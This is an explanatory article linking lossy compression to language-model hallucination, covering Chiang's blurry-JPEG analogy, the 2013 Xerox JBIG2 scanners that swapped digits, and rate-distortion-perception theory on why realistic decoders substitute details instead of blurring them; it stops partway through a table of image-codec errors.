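# Plausible Substitution Errors: Lossy Compression and Hallucination in Language Models

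## Lossy compression, language models and two kinds of error

Data compression stores information in fewer bits than its original form takes up. Lossy compression uses fewer bits than an exact copy needs, so the rebuilt data can only approximate the original. This can produce two kinds of error. A rebuilt photograph may be blurred, so that anyone can see detail is missing, or it may be sharp but show a wrong digit on a sign. Since 2023 some writers have described the false statements of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as errors of the second kind, in which the model loses a detail in training and produces a believable one in its place. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of this view in his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023).

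### Bits, encoders and decoders

A bit is a choice between 0 and 1. Eight bits distinguish 256 possibilities, which is enough to identify a letter of English text but not a day of the year. A compression system has an encoder, which turns the data into a shorter form, and a decoder, which rebuilds the data from that form.

In lossless compression, the rebuilt data match the original bit for bit. Most data can be compressed this way because they contain repetition, and an encoder can give short codes to common patterns. According to Chiang, the zip format shrinks a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia to about 300 megabytes, and by 2023 the best entry in a prize contest had shrunk it to 115. Random strings of bits have no repetition to exploit, and no lossless method can shorten them on average.

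Lossy methods go below that floor, usually by rounding. The standard example is JPEG, for decades the most popular format for photographs. Hofer and Böhme (2024) describe its steps in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. The encoder represents each eight-by-eight block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a set factor, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Larger factors round more of the fine patterns to zero, which makes the file smaller but removes fine detail.

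Lossy compression trades rate against distortion. The rate is the number of bits stored per item, such as a pixel or a fact. The distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, for instance as the average squared difference between pixels. With the best possible encoder, a lower rate means a higher distortion.

The choice of distortion measure matters a lot. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted parts of BBC news articles and had a language model restore the text. When a tenth of the text was left, the restorations scored about 0.84 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning on which a perfect match scores 1, but human judges found only 3% of the facts intact.

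### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token wᵢ in the vocabulary comes next, written p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters, passage by passage, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. A model with no search tool or supplied document has only its parameters to answer from. The plain-language guide *Language Models* (2023) explains that such models encode patterns in their training data and do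 not look the data up.

Language models sometimes give false answers, usually called hallucinations. The Merriam-Webster dictionary, as quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "plausible falsehoods" and notes a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or unsupported.

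"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Both errors count as hallucinations, though the second has little to do with memory, since the word was in the question.

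### Plausible substitution

A plausible substitution is a reconstruction error in which a wrong detail replaces one that was in the original but can no longer be determined from the stored form. The replacement is well-formed and of the same kind as the lost detail, and a reader without the original would accept it. The output gives no sign of the loss.

Hofer and Böhme compressed a 4.1-megabyte image in two ways, both to just under 160 kilobytes. In the JPEG version, a row of small digits became hard to read. The other version was made with HiFiC, a system whose decoder is a neural network trained to generate realistic images. The digits in the HiFiC version were legible, but 2264-7668 had become 2254-7664, and Google's character-recognition software read the same wrong number. The JPEG shows visible degradation, which is an error recognizable as an error, such as blur, noise, garbled text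 or a vague answer. Since the two files were almost the same size, the amount of compression cannot by itself explain the difference.

They call such errors "miscompression", and their test is whether an observer would describe the relevant part of the image differently. This covers omissions as well as substitutions, such as a church tower that has lost its cross or a park that has lost its visitors. The two are hard to separate in a picture, because something such as sky or grass has to fill the space. The distinction is easier in text, because leaving a date out of a summary makes no claim about the date.

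Abstention differs from both errors because the system gives no answer or replies that it does not know. Plain noise usually counts as visible degradation, because most random arrangements of pixels or letters don't look like anything. But changing one digit of a phone number at random still produces a phone number. Where nearly every possible output is well-formed, noise alone is enough to produce a plausible substitution.

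Zou and colleagues describe the errors in their restored articles as "plausible substitutions rather than visible damage" and measured how common they were. Four annotators, who did not know how much text the model had received, classified the facts in 54 restorations as preserved, distorted or missing. Of the two deletion rules, one spread the cuts over common and rare words alike, while the other first cut the kinds of token whose loss lowered the similarity score least.

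| Text kept | Deletion rule | Preserved | Distorted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spread evenly | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 50% | Least harm first | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 30% | Spread evenly | 16% | 31% | 54% |
| 30% | Least harm first | 26% | 43% | 32% |
| 10% | Spread evenly | 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 10% | Least harm first | 5% | 24% | 71% |

With half the text left, most of the damaged facts were wrong, but with a tenth left, most were missing. So heavier loss does not automatically mean more substitution. Invented facts with no basis in the source appeared in 4 of the 54 texts. The prompt told the model to add no new facts, which probably led it to leave more out, and the annotators disagreed most about whether facts were distorted or missing. The experiment also compresses a text and gives the model what remains, which differs from relying on training data that the model saw months earlier.

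### Hard cases

If a bridge opened in 1926 and a model says it opened "in the 1920s", the answer is true and still useful, and the degradation is visible because the reader can see that the exact year is missing. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of Einstein's birth date, where a model's answers may give different days but the same year, 1879. When they shortened one small model's birth and death dates to the year, accuracy rose from 38% to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had contained the right year. A hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879" is less informative because it doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. A less specific answer can still be a plausible substitution, as "in the 1920s" would be if the bridge had opened in 1931.

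Whether a garbled name is noticed depends on the reader. A Polish reader would easily spot "Kowalksi" as a misspelling of Kowalski, but other readers may miss it. A sensible standard is a reader who is competent in the language and the subject but has no access to the original. For that reader, "Kowalksi" is visible degradation, while "Kowalczyk", another ordinary Polish surname, is a plausible substitution. In one of the articles that Zou and colleagues restored, "general election" became "general Kennedy". A careful reader would notice this error because the phrase doesn't make sense, even though both words are real.

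If the stored form has lost a detail but the decoder guesses it correctly, no error has occurred and the guess does not count as a substitution. A count of wrong answers therefore underestimates how much detail was lost, by an amount that depends on the question. A blind guess is right about once in 365 times for a birthday, but half the time for a yes-or-no question.

An invented fact may have no original. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist the researchers had made up. Any title a model gives is a hallucination, but there is no correct title for it to replace. Missing coverage is a similar case, in which a real fact exists but never appeared in the training data. For a language model, "the original" therefore has to mean the training data.

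That choice makes some errors hard to classify. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday were plausible substitutions if the birthday was in its training data and guesses if it was not, but the dates would look the same either way. The choice also excludes falsehoods that a model copies faithfully from its source. The guide *Language Models* mentions one such falsehood, the widespread online claim that vaccines cause autism.

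### What blur would look like in text

When an image decoder has too little information to distinguish a 6 from an 8, it can average the two into a grey smudge, which lets the reader see that the digit is uncertain. A language model can't blend "Paris" and "Lyon" this way, because each token comes from a fixed list with no entry halfway between them. Dates can be averaged, but the result doesn't show the uncertainty either. The average of 1926 and 1930 is 1928, which looks just as definite as the other two years.

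The uncertainty is in the probabilities the model computes before a token is chosen. A model might give 1926 a probability of 40%, 1928 35% and 1930 25%. That spread is the textual counterpart of a smudge. The program then picks one year and prints only that, so the reader can't see the others. *CoTS* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which choosing a single token guarantees readable text but discards the alternatives. Tokens can be blended inside the model, where each corresponds to a list of numbers. The method in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) feeds a weighted mixture of candidate tokens back into the next step of the calculation, though the reader still receives whole tokens.

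Errors in compressed text can also be obvious. In a tongue-in-cheek paper, *Semantic and generative models for lossy text compression*, Witten, Bell and colleagues (1992) proposed replacing every word with a shorter one from a thesaurus. The method cut their opening paragraph from twelve lines to nine and turned "the research paradigms of text and image compression" into "the dig plans of work and bust compression". They also proposed a program that generated imitation Hemingway from a 32-bit number. To compress a story, one would find the number whose output came closest and store only that. The result would be fairly grammatical and in the right style, so readers might not notice if its events differed from those in the source.

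As language models have improved, they have moved from obvious errors to ones that are harder to see. Ivgi and colleagues pushed models beyond what they could recall and found that the weaker ones tended to repeat themselves, while larger and longer-trained ones produced new, false items. On questions about made-up subjects, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger models from the same family. The pattern is clear enough in these tests, but all of the models are old by now, and the questions required long lists, which leaves little room for a short honest answer.

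### Chiang's comparison

Chiang opens with a Xerox copier that printed one room's floor area on all three rooms of a plan. He then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the Internet forever and want to store a copy of the Web on a server with 1% of the necessary space. Lossless compression can't make the text small enough, so they write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead, which loses the exact quotations. They then add an interface that answers questions with the gist of what remains. Chiang thinks the result sounds a lot like ChatGPT.

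On this view the model is a blurry copy, but the blur is hard to see because its answers are always grammatical. Hallucinations are "compression artifacts", and like the copier's labels they are so believable that one has to check the originals to find them. Chiang argues that if 99% of the text is gone, we should expect a good deal of fabrication. He also thinks the loss makes the model seem smarter than it is, because a program that paraphrases looks like a student who has understood the material, while one that quoted verbatim would look like a search engine.

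The central observation, that a fluent decoder can hide a loss that a clumsy one would expose, is sound. Other parts of the argument are less precise. The hundred-to-one ratio comes from Chiang's thought experiment and was not measured on an actual model. He takes the originals to be "either the Web or our own knowledge of the world", but these differ wherever the Web is wrong or lacks information. He also explains the model's behaviour as interpolation, the way an image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours. Averaging produces blur, but the copier went wrong by reusing a stored shape, a mechanism that more closely resembles what happens when a model gives a false date.

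According to the essay, the analogy will no longer apply once models write text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train new models. That test now looks too easy to pass. Ellinger and Groh trained four models partly on rewritten samples of each model's own answers, and all four became more accurate on dates. Some of that gain came from giving less precise answers, so it is little evidence that the models had stopped losing detail.

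*Do You Remember?* (2026) goes further than Chiang and proposes that all hallucination, in every generative system, results from lossy compression followed by decompression. The imaginary manga artist is a difficulty for this claim, since there was no fact about the artist to lose. How much of the claim is right depends on several narrower questions. Why does one decoder blur while another substitutes? Does a language model literally compress its training data, and could a shortage of memory alone make it produce confident false facts? Which facts go wrong, and how many errors come instead from missing coverage, or from training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance? Which of the checks that would expose a wrong digit in a scan still work when there is no original to compare against?

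## How Xerox scanners replaced one digit with another

The Xerox machine in Chiang's essay was one of a range of office scanners that, from about 2005 to 2013, could swap characters in the documents they scanned. The German computer scientist David Kriesel found the fault in July 2013 and described it in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The scanners saved each page as an image, and the way they compressed that image caused the errors. Text recognition wasn't the cause, because Kriesel had switched it off.

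### Storing each shape once

The affected scans were PDFs that used JBIG2, a format for images in which every pixel is either black or white. A printed page repeats the same few dozen shapes hundreds of times, and JBIG2 saves space by letting an encoder store a shape once and reuse it. Ye and Cosman (2003), in *Fast and memory efficient text image compression with JBIG2*, describe the steps:

1. The encoder cuts the page into "symbols". A symbol is a connected patch of black pixels, usually one character. An extra step puts the dot of an "i" back on its stem.
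2. It compares symbols with one another and works out what percentage of their pixels differ. If the figure is below a set threshold, the two symbols match.
3. It groups matching symbols, picks one from each group as the representative, and stores the representatives in a dictionary of small pictures.
4. For every symbol on the page, it records a position and the number of the best match in the dictionary.

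The decoder then draws the dictionary pictures on a blank page at the recorded positions.

In the simplest version, pattern matching and substitution, the encoder stores nothing else about a matched symbol. This discards the tiny differences between one printed 6 and the next, which readers don't need. But if the encoder matches a 6 to an 8, the decoder draws an 8. The 8 comes from elsewhere in the document, usually in the same typeface and size, so it looks as if it belongs there. The file holds no record that the match was poor or that the original page had a 6.

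Soft pattern matching begins in the same way, but the encoder stores more than the number of the dictionary picture. It also stores the differences between that picture and the symbol on the page, which Kriesel calls a difference image. A difference image is a kind of residual, meaning extra stored bits that correct a prediction or a reused pattern back to the exact original. If the best match for a 6 is an 8, the residual turns the 8 back into a 6, so a bad match only makes the file a little larger. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's software, but he concluded from the results that the company had apparently left this correction out.

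However, soft pattern matching doesn't always preserve an exact copy. To save more space, an encoder can alter a symbol to look more like its match and then store the altered symbol exactly. According to the PDF Association, German rules for scans that replace paper originals bar both methods.

### The matching threshold

The error rate of pattern matching and substitution depends on how much two symbols can differ and still count as a match. Ye and Cosman compressed twelve scanned pages, mostly of text, and counted a substitution error whenever a person would see a different character than in the original.

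| Method | Wrong symbols | Average file size |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution, up to 20% of pixels may differ | about 3% | 10,105 bytes |
| The same, with extra checks on shape | 0.25% | 13,434 bytes |
| Substitution, up to 10% of pixels may differ | 0.12% | 16,687 bytes |
| Lossy soft matching, with checks on shape | 0.04% | 13,024 bytes |

At a 3% error rate, a page of 2,000 characters would have about 60 wrong ones. The typical confusions were between "b" and "h", "c" and "e", "i" and "l", and "u" and "n". A percentage counts all pixels equally, though only a few of them may identify a letter. In one of Ye and Cosman's examples, a cluster of ten pixels at the bottom distinguished a "b" from an "h".

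Their shape checks use features such as the number of enclosed holes. A "b" has one and an "h" has none. The same check should separate a 6, which has one hole, from an 8, which has two, if the scan is sharp enough to keep the holes open.

Small print is at greater risk because it has fewer pixels to compare. By a rough calculation, a digit in 7-point Arial scanned at 200 dots per inch is 14 pixels high and 10 wide. A 10% threshold would allow 14 of those 140 pixels to differ, which might be enough to close the gap in a 6 and make it an 8. Xerox's actual threshold is unknown.

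Soft matching with shape checks produced smaller files and fewer errors than the strict 10% threshold, so file size alone does not determine the error rate. However, it took 156 seconds a page on Ye and Cosman's computer, compared with 10 seconds for substitution with shape checks. They recommended the faster method for real-time use, and an office scanner has to work in real time.

### A format and its encoders

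JBIG2 did not require Xerox to compress pages this way. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019), defines what a valid file contains and what image a decoder must produce from it. Each manufacturer designs its own encoder, including the test for whether two symbols are "essentially the same". If the encoded file specifies an 8 where the paper had a 6, a decoder that draws an 8 is working correctly. Kriesel also blamed the encoding, not the format.

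Engineers already knew about the risk. Ye and Cosman measured it ten years before Kriesel's discovery, and ISO/IEC's introduction names substitution errors as the hazard of lossy symbol coding. One remedy it proposes is to store corrections only for the pixels that could change which character a reader sees. But the lossy mode was very attractive. *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard* (1998) promised compression up to eight times that of existing standards, with "imperceptible loss of quality", though a swapped digit can also be imperceptible.

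Other encoders have made similar errors. In *JBIG2 Compression Issue*, a user of the PDFNet software reported that it had changed the Cyrillic letter "н" to "и", and the reply attributed this to lossy matching of similar shapes. *Installing the JBIG2 encoder* explains that the scanning tool OCRmyPDF once had a lossy JBIG2 mode, which its developers removed because it could confuse characters such as 6 and 8.

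### Kriesel's tests

The first error turned up on a construction plan that gave the area of each room in a small box. On a scanned and printed copy, one room was labelled about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013) gives the areas on the plan as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* adds that 21.11 became 14.13 in one test, so the whole label had changed, not just one digit. Kriesel suggested in *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause* that when print is small enough, a block of several characters can fit into one reusable patch.

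Kriesel scanned the plan on two machines. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, but the WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. Comparing two scans would therefore have exposed errors on the 7556 but not on the 7535. Kriesel did not explain why the machines differed. One possible reason is that two scans of the same page rarely give exactly the same pixels, so a borderline match can fall on either side of the threshold.

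In the next example, a table of costs that the 7535 had scanned several weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85. Someone noticed because the figures in such tables normally ascend, and the 85 was out of order. After Kriesel published the table, readers pointed out that a 60 had also become an 80. Kriesel had missed it even while looking for such errors.

For a more systematic test, Kriesel printed a page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it on the 7535. He ran text recognition software on the scan, compared its output with the original numbers, and checked by eye to rule out mistakes by the software. Many sixes had turned into eights, while nearby sixes were correct. The false eights had the dent on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks. Smudging could hardly have produced that dent, so the scanner must have replaced the 6 with a complete 8.

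Readers caught the errors in the plan and the table because they happened to know that bigger rooms have bigger areas and that costs run in order. On the test page, Kriesel could compare the scan with the original numbers. For most numbers in most documents, readers have neither a rule like these nor the original to check against. Kurt Pfeifle, commenting under Dastin's *Update on Scanning Issue* on Xerox's blog, pointed out that the rest of the sentence usually reveals a swapped letter, but that a number has no such context. In *Xerox announces software patch*, Kriesel made the related point that users can see that a scan is of poor quality and correct it, but that looking at the page doesn't help them catch substitutions.

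A scan can still contain signs that its encoder reused shapes. *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* describes groups of digits that Kriesel found to be identical pixel by pixel in scans from a third machine, a WorkCentre 7545. The test page had already been printed and scanned once, which had left small specks, so separate digits ought to have differed slightly. Identical digits show where the encoder reused a picture, but not whether it chose the right one, because a correct 8 copied from the dictionary also matches its neighbours exactly.

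### How Xerox's account changed

Kriesel told Xerox about the problem on 25 July 2013. Support staff visited and reproduced the errors but could not explain them. Kriesel published the findings about a week later, and they spread around the world within days.

The machines had three confusingly named quality settings. "Normal" compressed the most, "higher" was the factory default, and "highest" compressed the least. In Xerox's first statement, on 6 August, the engineer Francis Tse described the swaps as a trade-off of low quality and resolution settings. Tse also quoted a notice beside "normal" in the machines' web interface: "text quality degradation and character substitution errors may occur with some originals."

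That evening Tse and Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, spoke to Kriesel by telephone. According to Kriesel's notes in *Conference call with Xerox*, they said that the "normal" setting deliberately sacrificed data integrity to make files smaller and that the other settings used a different kind of compression. They accepted that the settings' names might mislead people. They could not explain why Xerox's support staff had not known about a risk the company had documented.

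The next day Dastin announced a patch to disable the strongest compression. With factory settings, Dastin wrote, "You will not see a character substitution issue". In reply to Pfeifle, Dastin defended the idea behind the mode, which was meant for jobs such as storing large numbers of low-quality images for reference or sending them over slow connections. The Register (2013) reported that Dastin told the BBC that 14 models dating back to 2005 used JBIG2 compression and that Xerox had known of possible problems with the standard for years.

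Other users were already reporting errors at the supposedly safe settings. On 8 August a commenter on Xerox's blog described swaps on two more models, even at the highest quality. A Xerox representative replied that the company was confident these were not character substitutions. On 9 August Kriesel found wrong digits on the 7545 at the default "higher" setting and 300 dots per inch, and Xerox reproduced the result on its own machines. Two days later Kriesel also tried "highest". *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reports that the same page was 21 kilobytes at "normal", 34 at "higher" and 67 at "highest", and that all three files contained wrong digits.

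On 11 August Dastin conceded that the default and highest settings made substitution much less likely but "due to a software bug" did not prevent it. Kriesel said the bug was eight years old. Users who had read the notice could have avoided the one setting with a documented limit, but on the 7545 no setting was safe. Dastin's posts contain no technical description of the bug. Kriesel interpreted it as having introduced loss into modes that should have been lossless.

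Xerox continued to say that the problem affected "stress documents", which have small type, stray pixels or several earlier scans. Kriesel objected that the sixes had been perfectly readable on paper. Both can be true, since a person can read a digit that takes up very few pixels. Kriesel's test page does fit Xerox's definition, because it has small type and had been scanned before. But construction plans and cost tables are ordinary documents to scan in an office, so the term made the problem sound more unusual than it was.

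In a Q&A dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) said that the problem affected only scanning to digital files, not printing, copying or traditional faxing. Dastin had explained that copying and printing used different image paths and that traditional fax used another compression method. Internet fax and scanning to email were at risk because they created a file in the same way as other scans. Kriesel's examples do not contradict this. The errors in the construction plan appeared when someone scanned it to a file and printed the file, so Chiang's story about a photocopier describes a scanning error.

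### Unreadable digits in place of wrong ones

Before Xerox admitted to the bug, one of Kriesel's readers found a partial remedy, which Kriesel passed on in *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*. The reader changed a ColorQube 9203 from "normal" to a higher quality setting. The scans became harder to read, with some characters illegible, but the number of wrong digits fell drastically, perhaps to zero. Kriesel tried the same change on the WorkCentre 7535, and its scans also became less legible but had far fewer errors.

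Changing one setting shifted the same machine's errors from plausible substitutions towards visible degradation. Kriesel published no error counts for the comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The change is still useful because a user who sees an illegible digit knows that something is wrong and can scan the page again.

A higher quality setting can make a page look worse, probably because the scanner no longer replaces ragged digits with cleaner ones from the dictionary. Xerox said at the time that the higher settings switched JBIG2 off altogether. That explanation can't be complete for every model, because Kriesel later found wrong digits at those settings on the 7545.

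The patch made the change permanent. Kriesel tested an early version on the 7545, and *Xerox patch pretested* reports that it removed pattern matching from all three modes. Files grew slightly, and pages looked poor at low resolution and the strongest compression. But each digit now came from its own place on the paper, so two sixes on the same page differed slightly. Kriesel found no wrong digits on test pages where he had previously seen them within seconds.

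Xerox released the first patches on 22 August and the last on 10 October. One customer commented under Xerox's *Final Scanning Software Patch Released* that a patched WorkCentre 7525 was still changing some numbers. Xerox staff met the customer, analysed the scans and reported that no substitution had occurred after the patch. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed the update, and Xerox had no central list of their owners, so Kriesel suspected that many would go on producing faulty scans. The patch also could not repair existing scans. If an old file contains an 8 from the dictionary, the pixels of the original digit are gone, and the only way to find out what it was is to check the paper document.

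## What makes a decoder substitute details instead of blurring them

When one of Kriesel's readers changed the quality setting on a Xerox machine, it produced illegible digits instead of wrong ones. Many lossy systems can fail in either way, and which failure occurs depends largely on how their designers measure success. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, makes this relationship precise, and tests on image and text systems show how far it holds in practice.

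### Why the smallest average error looks blurred

Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, asked how few bits are enough for a given accuracy. The answer is the rate-distortion function:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

X is the original and X̂ is the reconstruction. Δ is the distortion measure, E means the average over all originals, and D is the largest average distortion allowed. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the reconstruction contains about the original. The minimum is over every way of turning originals into reconstructions. No system can keep the average distortion at or below D with fewer than R(D) bits per item.

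Suppose distortion is measured by squared error and, given the compressed file, a pixel is equally likely to have been black (1) or white (0). A grey pixel (0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 in either case. A guess of black or white has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Grey therefore has the lower average error, even though the original had no grey in it.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the decoder with the smallest squared error outputs the average of all the originals that fit the data, weighted by how likely each one is. An average of sharp images is usually not sharp. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) explain in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that heavily compressed JPEGs are blurry because, when bits are scarce, the solution with the least squared error sets the fine wave patterns to zero.

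The blur disappears under a measure that counts only an exact match as a success and treats every other output as equally bad. The best decoder under this measure picks the single most probable original. Its output is always a valid original, but it favours common ones. Blau and Michaeli tested this on a picture made of 100 small squares. They drew each square at random from a collection of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, then added noise. As the noise increased, the decoder returned more and more blanks. The blanks are all identical, so the blank was by far the most common image in the collection, whereas each handwritten digit appeared only once.

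### Adding realism to the trade-off

Blurred images may be accurate on average, but nobody would take them for real photographs. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, therefore added a second requirement to Shannon's function. It concerns realism, which the image literature calls perceptual quality, and it applies to the decoder's outputs taken together. If p_X is the distribution of genuine images and p_X̂ the distribution of reconstructions, realism is high when the distance d between the two is small:

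R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

P is the largest distance allowed. When P is zero, no observer can tell reconstructions from genuine images better than chance. But a realistic reconstruction need not match its original. A decoder that ignored the file and returned a random photograph from a large collection would produce perfectly realistic reconstructions.

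Blau and Michaeli proved that R(D, P) never falls when either limit becomes stricter. They also proved that, for nearly every distortion measure, perfect realism requires extra bits at some levels of distortion. Designers who insist on it have to accept a larger file or a less accurate image. Replacing squared error with a better measure of similarity may reduce this tradeoff, but it won't eliminate it.

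Their simplest example is a string of zeros and ones in which one symbol in ten is a 1. If the compressed file is empty, the most accurate decoder outputs only zeros. It misses every 1, so it is wrong 10% of the time, and its output looks nothing like the source. A perfectly realistic decoder has to output a 1 a tenth of the time, without knowing where the real 1s were. It misses a real 1 in 9% of positions and, because its output has to look realistic, adds a false 1 in another 9%, for a total error of 18%.

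Hamdi and Gündüz give a general argument for why this has to happen at low rates. A decoder that uses no random numbers returns one fixed output for each possible file. If the files are n·R bits long, there are at most 2^(n·R) of them, so the outputs can't be more varied than n·R bits allow. Genuine data are more varied than that, because lossy compression by definition uses fewer bits than the data contain. In symbols, with M for the file, Y for the output and H for entropy, the measure of variety in bits:

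H(Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ n·R < n·H(X)

A decoder whose outputs match genuine data in every statistical respect must use random numbers to replace the variety lost in compression, because it has no other source. The details it adds this way don't come from the original.

The demand for realism also rules out leaving a detail blank. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) considers data made up of several components, each with a bell-shaped distribution. If only accuracy matters, the best system drops the weakest components when bits run short, much as JPEG drops fine wave patterns. Under perfect realism, it must keep every component in the output at its normal strength, even when the file contains almost no information about that component.

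These proofs simplify the data. Hamdi and Gündüz model an image as a long series of independent symbols, which real images are not. They also define realism over a whole collection of outputs, while people judge images one at a time. Under some weaker definitions of realism, a decoder needs no random numbers. Invention doesn't have to be random in practice either. The Xerox scanners inserted wrong digits by a fixed matching rule, and a decoder that always picks the most probable original uses no randomness either.

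### How much accuracy realism costs

For squared error, the price of perfect realism has a ceiling. Blau and Michaeli proved that

R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

where ∞ means that there is no realism requirement. In other words, a system can become perfectly realistic without using more bits if its designers accept at most twice the squared error.

A decoder achieves this by picking one original at random from all those that fit the file, each according to its probability given the file. For the black-or-white pixel, this doubles the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. The error doubles in general because the true original and the decoder's pick are two independent draws from the same set of candidates, with the same probabilities. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice that between one draw and the mean, which is what the blurring decoder outputs.

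*Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (Yang and Mandt, 2026) makes this result more precise. If the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, then at a given rate the best perfectly realistic system has exactly twice the squared error of the best blurring one. Sharing random numbers can reduce the extra error. The two systems can use the same encoder, because the one that is best for squared error is also best for realism. The same compressed file can therefore go to a decoder that blurs details or one that invents them. Blending the two outputs gives the best possible tradeoff between squared error and realism at every level in between.

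One system Yang and Mandt review, HFD, comes close to this design. An ordinary neural network first rebuilds a smooth, blurry image from the file. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then turns it into a sharp one. The smooth version takes little compute to produce, and they suggest it could serve as a preview. A user who saw both could tell which details the diffusion model had added.

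So the decoder can determine whether a system blurs a detail or substitutes a wrong one, even when the stored bits are the same. The factor of two understates the difference for a reader, because squared error only measures differences between pixels. A smudged digit and a wrong digit may have similar squared errors, but a reader can tell that something is wrong only when the digit is smudged.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, looked at the uncertainty of the error instead of its average size. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as

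U = (1/2πe) · exp(2·h(X|Y)/d)

where Y is the degraded image, h(X|Y) is the entropy of the original once Y is known, and d is the number of values to restore. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, U is just the variance. It measures what the degradation destroyed, and no restoration method can reduce it.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the uncertainty of a perfectly realistic restoration is at least 2U. This is a lower bound, whereas Blau and Michaeli's doubling of squared error is an upper bound. They also use a stricter form of realism, which requires the restorations of each degraded image to be distributed like the originals that could have produced it. The factor of two again arises because the restoration and the true original are then independent draws, and the difference between two draws is more spread out than either one.

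They checked the trade-off on programs that enlarge photographs fourfold and programs that fill in missing regions. None of the programs combined high realism with low uncertainty, and near the limit a small gain in realism came with a large rise in uncertainty. The entropy of whole images is hard to compute, so they plotted an upper bound instead. Their formula assumes continuous quantities such as brightness, so the exact factor of two doesn't apply to words or digits, although the reasoning about independent draws does.

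### Handwritten digits at two bits

To make the trade-off visible, Blau and Michaeli trained 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each encoder turned an image into a few numbers and rounded each of them to one of a fixed set of levels, which capped the number of bits. The training minimized

distortion + λ · (distance from genuine digits)

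where the distortion was squared error. A third network, trained to tell reconstructions from genuine digits, supplied the estimate of the distance. The 98 pairs differed in their number of bits and in λ, the weight on realism. The decoders also received random noise, so that one code could produce many different outputs.

With λ at zero, the decoders were trained for squared error alone, and the digits became blurrier as the number of bits fell. With a high λ, the digits stayed crisp even at 2 bits, but most of the 2-bit reconstructions showed the wrong digit. A 7 might become a well-drawn 9. The decoders trained for squared error alone were more accurate on average, but their outputs were much less convincing.

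The digits come out wrong so often because two bits make only four codes, and there are ten digits. Whatever the encoder does, a decoder that always draws a definite digit can be right for at most about four images in ten. The blurring decoder had no more information, but its output showed how little it had, since at 2 bits it could produce only four different images. The realistic decoder produced a different image every time, but that variety came from the added noise and carried no information about the originals.

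Blau and Michaeli repeated the experiment with a distortion measure that also compared images by the features a digit-recognition network extracts. The trade-off became somewhat weaker but remained. In their earlier paper, they had trained several networks to remove noise from digits, each with a different weight on realism. As the weight rose, the outputs gradually went from "blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate", so a designer can choose a point between the two extremes.

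### Wrong details in neural image codecs

Codecs, the programs that compress and rebuild images, behave similarly on real photographs. In Hofer and Böhme's comparison, the codec HiFiC compressed an image from 11.9 bits per pixel to 0.46 and returned crisp but wrong digits, while a JPEG of the same size made the digits hard to read. HiFiC is trained much like the digit decoders, with a rival network that pushes its decoder towards outputs that look genuine. The two codecs have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect as cleanly as the theory does.

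To find more cases, Hofer and Böhme compressed three standard image collections with five neural codecs. They inspected reconstructions of 552 images by eye and used maps of the differences where they needed help. All five codecs altered the meaning of some details. Hofer and Böhme then concentrated on HiFiC and a second codec, CDC, because both use generative decoders and their errors looked the most authentic. They sorted the errors by what had happened to the image:

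| Category | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
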